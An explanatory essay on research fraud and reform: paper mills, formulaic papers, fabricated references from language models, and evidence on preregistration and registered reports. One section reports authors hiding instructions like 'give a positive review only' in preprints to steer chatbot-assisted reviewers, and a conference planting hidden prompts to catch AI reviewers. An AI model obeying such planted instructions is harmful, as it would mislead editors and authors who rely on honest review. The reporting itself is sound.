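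Richardson and colleagues also followed ARDA, a company that lists journals in which it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One listed journal, on HIV/AIDS care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Scopus later removed a third of the listed journals that were in its database in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. ARDA then replaced some of the removed journals with new ones, so removing a journal may only send the papers elsewhere.

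### How many papers come from mills?

Richardson and colleagues combined several lists of suspect papers, 32,786 in total, to measure how fast their number was growing. Experts had compiled the lists mostly by looking for text, images or other content that unrelated papers shared. The number of suspect papers published each year had doubled about every 1.5 years, while the number of scientific papers as a whole doubles every 15 years.

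The lists include only papers that somebody has noticed, and people have been looking harder. If investigators found 1% of fake papers at one time and 2% eighteen months later, the count would double even if the mills' output had not grown. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that changes in detection could distort the trend. The growth in fraud is therefore less certain than the well-established growth in detected papers.

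Retractions are firmer evidence about individual papers, because a journal has looked into each case or at least each batch. *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles* (Price, 2026) reprints the summary of a study by Michelle Cheng, Yang and Allen, who found 10,409 retracted paper mill papers in Retraction Watch's database up to 2024, 87.8% of them from China. Retractions peaked in 2023, but that reflects when publishers acted rather than when the mills were busiest. A single publisher can have a large effect on retraction counts, and Wiley alone has retracted more than 11,300 papers for various reasons.

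In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026), Scancar, Byrne and colleagues tried to find paper mill publications that had not been retracted. They trained a program on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers, then applied it to cancer research from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 papers, or 9.87%, according to China Medical News' *One in three Chinese cancer papers flagged as paper mill publications* (2026).

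A flag means only that a paper's wording resembles that of known mill papers. If the program wrongly flagged 5% of genuine papers, roughly half of its flags would be mistakes. Since most retracted mill papers come from China, the program may also have learned to recognise phrases that honest Chinese authors use. An editor could sensibly use it to decide which submissions to check first, but it can't show that a particular paper is fake.

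### Papers by formula

Language models have made it much easier to write a paper, and public health data provide a huge number of possible topics. The US survey NHANES records the health, diet and blood test results of thousands of Americans, and anyone can download the data. Its latest round has over 700 variables, which make about 245,000 possible pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance.

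Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that link one such variable to one health condition. They found an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. They also identified 28 papers that each reported a different link with depression. Only 13 of those links remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number tested. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, 10 left out some of the years for which data were available. Leaving out years can be a form of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting only those that give the desired result.

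Some of these papers are near copies of others. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers that tested the same link in essentially the same population as another paper. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three of the 411 reported a link between low vitamin D and depression. A more thorough analysis had found that this link disappears after accounting for diet and access to food. That analysis had 2 citations, while the three simpler papers had 30 in total.

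Neither study shows that language models or paper mills produced these papers. The timing is consistent with that explanation, and Maupin and colleagues showed that it would be easy to do. They used language models to rewrite three published papers, spending about two hours on each, and a leading plagiarism checker flagged none of them. But an honest researcher who doesn't know the literature could also publish a duplicate.

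### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are easier to trace to language models, which often make up plausible titles. In May 2026 Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. News reports often say twelvefold, which is the increase in fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues say that more paper mill activity and changes in which journals are indexed may also have contributed.

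*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a far higher estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025, in just four collections of papers. In the journal papers it sampled, about 1 reference in 370 was invented by August 2025, compared with 1 in 24,000 over the whole period of the *Lancet* audit. The audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of them (HealthDay, 2026). An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit probably missed most invented references.

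Zhao and colleagues' figure is an estimate, not a count of confirmed fakes. They measured how many references they could not match to any known publication, subtracted the rate found before language models became common, and assumed that the trend up to August would continue for the rest of the year. Subtracting the earlier rate matters because software often misreads reference lists. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own earlier claim that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. Software that reads PDF files can lose a space in a web identifier and make a real reference look invented.

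Most of the affected papers have only one or two invented references, so their authors probably copied a few from a language model without checking them. Peer review rarely catches them. Zhao and colleagues traced preprints (papers posted before review) to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references were still there. Researchers whose papers contained such references had also increased their output since 2022 by more than comparable researchers had. This fits the idea that language models help people publish more with less care, but it doesn't show that pressure to publish was the reason.

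### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 preprints contained hidden instructions for language models, according to TechRepublic's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*. Their authors had used white or tiny text for instructions such as "give a positive review only", in case a reviewer pasted the paper into a chatbot. One author defended this as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules against using AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects that defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. To detect AI use, an author could have told the chatbot to insert an odd phrase instead.

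Conference organisers now set that kind of trap. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that ICML, a large machine learning conference, hid instructions in every submission and caught hundreds of reviewers who had used AI against the rules. ICML rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, for breaches of its policy on AI reviews. Far more reviewers have therefore been caught using a chatbot to do their work than authors trying to exploit this. At another conference, one reviewer mistook the organisers' message for an author's and at first rejected the paper.

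### Withdrawing the reward

In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying bonuses for indexed papers and to stop relying on counts of them in hiring and promotion. Committees were to judge a few representative works instead.

Demand for easy papers continued. Of the formulaic NHANES papers that Suchak and colleagues found, 2 of the 25 from 2014 to 2020 had a lead author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. In a survey from 2022 and 2023, which Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7% of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China said they had bought or sold papers, let others write papers for them or written papers for others, though some of this may have happened before 2020. Language models also arrived soon after the new rules, so we can't tell from these figures whether the problem would have been worse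 without the rules.

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of journal editors and publishers began drafting in 2012, asks institutions not to judge individual papers or researchers by journal impact factors. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), a mostly European group founded in 2022, go further and promise to rely mainly on expert judgement, using numbers to support it. There is no good evidence yet on whether either agreement has made published research more reliable. A fair test would follow researchers before and after their university changed its rules and compare them with similar researchers elsewhere, much as the studies of Italy's promotion rules did with self-citation.

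Judging candidates on fewer papers could also replace the pressure to publish more with pressure to publish spectacular results. If only a candidate's best three papers count, a fourth adds nothing, but one such result becomes more valuable. Smaldino and McElreath expect competition for places in prestigious journals to favour surprising findings, which are more likely to be false.

### Why committees keep counting

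Smaldino and McElreath would like committees to resist counting papers, but they admit that counting saves time. If 300 people apply for a job and each has 20 papers, reading them all at an hour per paper would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Reading three papers from each applicant would still take 900 hours.

Experts can also be unfair. Smaldino and McElreath cite evidence that graduates of less prestigious universities face discrimination when applying for academic jobs. If a committee stops counting papers but has no time to read them, it may rely even more on the name of an applicant's university or supervisor. An outsider can at least point to a publication record, and a committee that ignores it has to explain why.

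## Does preregistration stop researchers from selecting significant results?

Scientists need statistically significant results, and they can get them by reporting only the analyses that worked. To prevent this, reformers promote preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data. It probably helps when the plan is detailed and somebody checks that the researchers followed it, but many plans are vague and many go unchecked.

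Researchers usually judge significance by the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect (the null hypothesis). By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to find out whether it is biased. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 about 5.7% of the time, so the p-value for 60 heads is 0.057, just above the threshold. One more head would lower the p-value to 0.035 and make the result significant.

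The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Almost all coins are fair, so a coin that lands heads 61 times in 100 flips is probably still fair, even though the p-value is below 0.05. With that threshold, researchers who test effects that don't exist, and report every test, will wrongly find an effect only about 5% of the time.

### How significance became a target

The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised the 0.05 threshold in the 1920s as a convenient way to decide which results deserved attention. Journals came to prefer results that passed it, a tendency called publication bias. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites Fanelli's analysis of more than 4,600 papers, in which the share reporting positive results exceeded 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. The review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports that 96% of abstracts from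 1990 to 2015 that gave p-values included one of 0.05 or less.

Researchers themselves also hold back results. In a survey reported in *The state of null results*, 68% of researchers who had obtained null results had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal.

If people report only their significant results, a 5% significance threshold no longer limits false positives to 5% of the reported tests of effects that don't exist. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of such effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is the same if 20 laboratories run one test each and only those with significant results publish. Developers who test many versions of a chatbot and publish the best score benefit from luck in the same way.

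P-hacking has the same effect within a single study. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated 15,000 experiments in which nothing had any effect. Each began with 20 people per group, and the simulated researcher was free to make some ordinary choices after seeing the data:

| Choice left open | Experiments with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
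| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or don't | 11.7% |
| Run three groups and report all of them or any two | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Four independent chances of these sizes would give a combined rate of only about 36%. The rate is much higher because researchers can also combine the choices. For example, a researcher could find no significant result in either outcome until they both drop one group and adjust for gender.

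Simmons and colleagues also p-hacked a real experiment with 20 students. Those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than those who heard another song (p = 0.040). The ages came from the students' dates of birth, so the song could not have changed them. Simmons and colleagues don't think most p-hacking is dishonest. Researchers often have no obvious right way to analyse their data, and they easily persuade themselves that the analysis that gave a significant result is the best one.

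Selection for significance can be detected in published results. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomised experiments in 15 leading economics journals. They converted each result to a *z*-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 in either direction. They found a spike of results just above 1.96 and a slight shortage just below it, although real effects wouldn't be expected to cluster there. We can't tell from the spike whether authors or journals selected the results, and this method misses p-hacking that takes a result well past the threshold.

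### What each kind of plan fixes in advance

People use "preregistration" to mean several things. In psychology it normally includes an analysis plan. In economics it can be a short entry in a public registry, and only about half of the researchers who use the main registry attach a plan. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) treats preregistration and registered reports as the same thing, although they block different kinds of selection.

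| Format | What researchers commit to | Selecting analyses | Selecting which studies to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic registration | That the study exists, and usually its main outcomes | Harder to switch the main outcome unnoticed | Missing studies become visible, but journals can still reject null results |
| Detailed analysis plan | Hypotheses, outcomes, exclusions and statistical tests | Blocked if the researchers follow the plan | As above |
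| Registered report | The same, after reviewers have approved it | Blocked, and reviewers check | Blocked, because the journal has already accepted the paper |

A plan also makes it harder to invent a hypothesis after seeing the data and present it as a prediction. All of the formats allow unplanned analyses but require researchers to label them, so that readers know which results come from tests the hypothesis had a fair chance of failing.

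Registered reports date from a 2012 proposal, according to Chambers and Tzavella (2021). Authors submit their question, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can ask for changes before the study begins. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. In 2026 *Nature* opened the format to every discipline, according to Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines*.

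### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before their results were published, while none of the earlier ones were.

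Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on an outcome related to heart disease other than their main one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin also looked for other explanations for the fall. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with another effective treatment. A shortage of promising new drugs is an unlikely cause, because most of the treatments had done well in earlier studies. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the fall.

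Another reason for caution is that twelve of the later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. They probably began before they could register. Their researchers may still have committed to a main outcome before seeing the results, but the study doesn't compare trials that had a plan from the start with trials that didn't.

### Does a plan help without a promise to publish?

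In psychology, the largest difference in how often results support the hypothesis is between ordinary papers and registered reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Preregistration alone seems to reduce selection much less than registered reports do. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects, though they typically had larger samples and more often included an advance calculation of how many people they needed. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary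 Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues reviewed research from several fields and found mixed evidence on preregistration but much clearer evidence that registered reports reduce selection. Some of the studies that seemed to favour preregistration had counted registered reports as preregistered studies.

Brodeur and colleagues studied 314 economics articles, 83 of which described a trial registered before the trial ended. Of those 83, 44 had an analysis plan, so the researchers could separate the effect of registration from the effect of having a plan. Registration by itself made no visible difference. They estimated that a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one if the trial was preregistered, and 1.67 times as likely if it was not.

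Among the preregistered trials, the figure was 1.38 for those with a plan and 2.09 for those without. Of the results close to the 5% threshold, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in trials with a plan. This suggests that plans help, but there was no such difference at the 10% threshold. Trials with plans also did not have significantly fewer results just past the 5% threshold than trials that were never preregistered, so part of the contrast may arise because preregistered trials without plans had unusually many. Brodeur and colleagues had not preregistered this part of their analysis, and they call it exploratory.

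They also warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory, and describe this as a variant of Goodhart's law. Researchers who choose to write a careful plan may be careful in other ways, whereas those who need a plan to get published can write a vague one. Something similar may already have happened with registration. The American Economic Association's journals have required authors to register field experiments since January 2018, but only 35% of the test results from those journals came from trials registered before they ended. Some articles were probably submitted before the rule took effect, but authors could also satisfy the rule by registering a finished trial.

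### Vague plans and undeclared changes

A plan restricts researchers only if it is specific. A plan to measure "health outcomes" allows dozens of choices, while one to measure "incidence of cardiac arrest" allows few. In the preregistered economics articles, about a third of the estimates were for outcomes that weren't in the registration, and eight articles reported none of their registered outcomes among their main results.

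Even specific plans don't stop researchers from selecting results if nobody compares the plans with the paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They accepted any change that the researchers had declared, but still found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%). In thirteen trials, researchers failed to report at least one planned main outcome. Across all the trials, 45% of planned secondary outcomes were missing, and researchers had added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

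Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting rules that the trials broke. Editors who don't enforce the rules when outsiders report violations are unlikely to look for violations themselves.

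Researchers sometimes change their preregistered plans for reasons other than getting a better result. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compares 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, more than half added a new one, and 18% reversed the direction of a prediction. But there was not enough evidence that the added hypotheses were more likely to be significant, and reviewers may have asked for some of them. The evidence of bias is stronger in medicine. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which switched outcomes favoured significant results in half of the trials examined.

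Maziarz, in a paper accepted for a 2026 philosophy of science conference, argues that even a perfect plan allows what he calls "pre-hacking", in which researchers choose a design because they expect it to produce a publishable result, such as one that contradicts earlier work. For example, someone who wants to overturn a finding about a drug could preregister a trial with a very low dose and honestly report that the drug had no effect. Reviewers of a registered report might object to the dose, but a registry would only record it.

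### A retracted success story

A 2023 paper by Protzko and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to show that these reforms worked. Four laboratories had spent six years testing each other's findings, using preregistration, large samples and open materials. They produced 16 new findings, and 86% of the attempts to repeat them succeeded. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes preregistration, announced the results under the title *The reforms are working*. Its executive director was a co-author of the paper.

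The study had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way, so it could not show that the reforms had caused the high success rate, as Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected in a critique quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023). The laboratories might have picked effects that are easy to repeat. In their later *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer added that the project had not originally set out to study replicability, and that its authors had not preregistered the replicability analyses, although their paper said they had.

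The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice, which Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, mentions the missing preregistration and says the authors had selected outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, found that the definition of a "discovery" sometimes covered the pilot studies and sometimes only the later tests.

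The critics could prove their case partly because the project's plans and files were public, so the retraction doesn't show that preregistration fails. But the false statement about preregistration had passed peer review, even though one reviewer had complained about missing details of the pilot studies. Readers who trusted the word "preregistered" without opening the files would have been misled.

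*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports attempts to repeat 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 151 of the claims (55%) were replicated. This result can't be compared directly with the retracted figure of 86%, because the two projects tested different kinds of finding.

### Do researchers use registered reports for different questions?

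The gap between 96% and 44% would be misleading if researchers used registered reports mainly for hypotheses they doubted, and there is some reason to think they do. The guidelines of a consumer research journal (JCR, 2026) recommend the format for choosing between competing theories, measuring an effect precisely, or studying questions where the answer could go either way. They discourage it for speculative ideas where some results would be uninformative. This advice is sensible, because a journal would not want to commit to publishing a study that may teach readers nothing, but it means that the two kinds of paper address different questions.

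A rough calculation limits how much of the gap this can explain. Suppose every study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is generous, and a 5% chance of a false positive. If a share *t* of the hypotheses is true, honest reporting gives

share of positive results = 0.80*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*)

Under these assumptions, the 44% in registered reports would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true (*t* = 0.52). No value of *t* could produce the 96% in ordinary papers, because only 80% of studies would succeed even if every hypothesis were true. Differences in the hypotheses tested could explain at most 36 of the 52 percentage points between the two rates, and only if researchers who write ordinary papers never tested a false hypothesis. Selection would have to explain the other 16 points, or more if the studies had a lower chance of detecting real effects.

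Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared studies on an early parapsychology registry with unregistered studies published in journals over the same period. In the registered studies, 16% of results were significant, compared with 46.6% in the unregistered ones. If psychic powers don't exist, all of the hypotheses were false, so the difference must come from how researchers ran, analysed or published the studies, rather than from their saving true hypotheses for unregistered studies. However, more careful researchers may have been more likely to register, and the comparison group included only studies published in journals. Even 16% is more than the 5% we would expect from single, well-run tests of effects that don't exist.

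Researchers who judged the quality of registered reports directly rated them above similar ordinary papers for rigour, but saw little difference in how novel the questions were, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*. This counts slightly against the idea that the format attracts only dull or doubtful questions. The comparison depends on how well the papers were matched, because nobody had assigned authors to a format at random. Nosek (2022), in *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports*, proposed an experiment that would do so, which could measure the format's effect much more convincingly than any of the comparisons above.

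### Why preregistration is harder to enforce in machine learning

Machine learning researchers also tend to publish their successes. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93% of the papers, the authors claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions of those methods. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning performs worse.

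An analysis plan would not stop researchers from comparing their method with a weak one, because they could write that comparison into the plan. A registered report might, since reviewers would see the proposed comparison before anyone knew the results. Workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tried a version of this in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers judged proposals without results, and authors ran their experiments afterwards. Such trials can show whether the format is practical, but the authors who volunteer for them are probably not the ones most tempted to select their results.

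It would be hard to enforce the same preregistration rules in medicine and machine learning. A heart trial takes years and involves hospitals and thousands of patients, so researchers can't secretly run it first and register it later. A small machine learning experiment may take 20 minutes on data that anyone can download. In one working day, a researcher could try 20 versions of a method, register the one that did best, and publish the result as a successful prediction.

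Repeating the experiment after registration wouldn't necessarily expose this. A second drug trial would recruit new patients, and a lucky result would usually disappear. But a program that runs again on the same data with the same random seed (the number that determines its random choices) gives nearly the same result, even if the first was due to luck. A journal could choose new seeds after the researcher has registered. But the method might still suit the test questions by chance, so the final comparison would also need data the researcher had never seen. Held-out tests already provide this safeguard when somebody else controls them.

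Researchers also can't plan all of their work in advance, because they develop methods by trial and error. They could still preregister the final comparison, including the rival methods, how much they will tune each one, the number of runs and the rule for naming a winner.

Cheap experiments are, however, easier to check. If researchers publish their code, a sceptical reader can run it with 20 new random seeds and a stronger rival method for little more than the cost of the computing time, which is impossible with a heart trial. Preregistration would be easier to enforce for the largest training runs, because even a rich company can't afford to run each of them 20 times and register the best.
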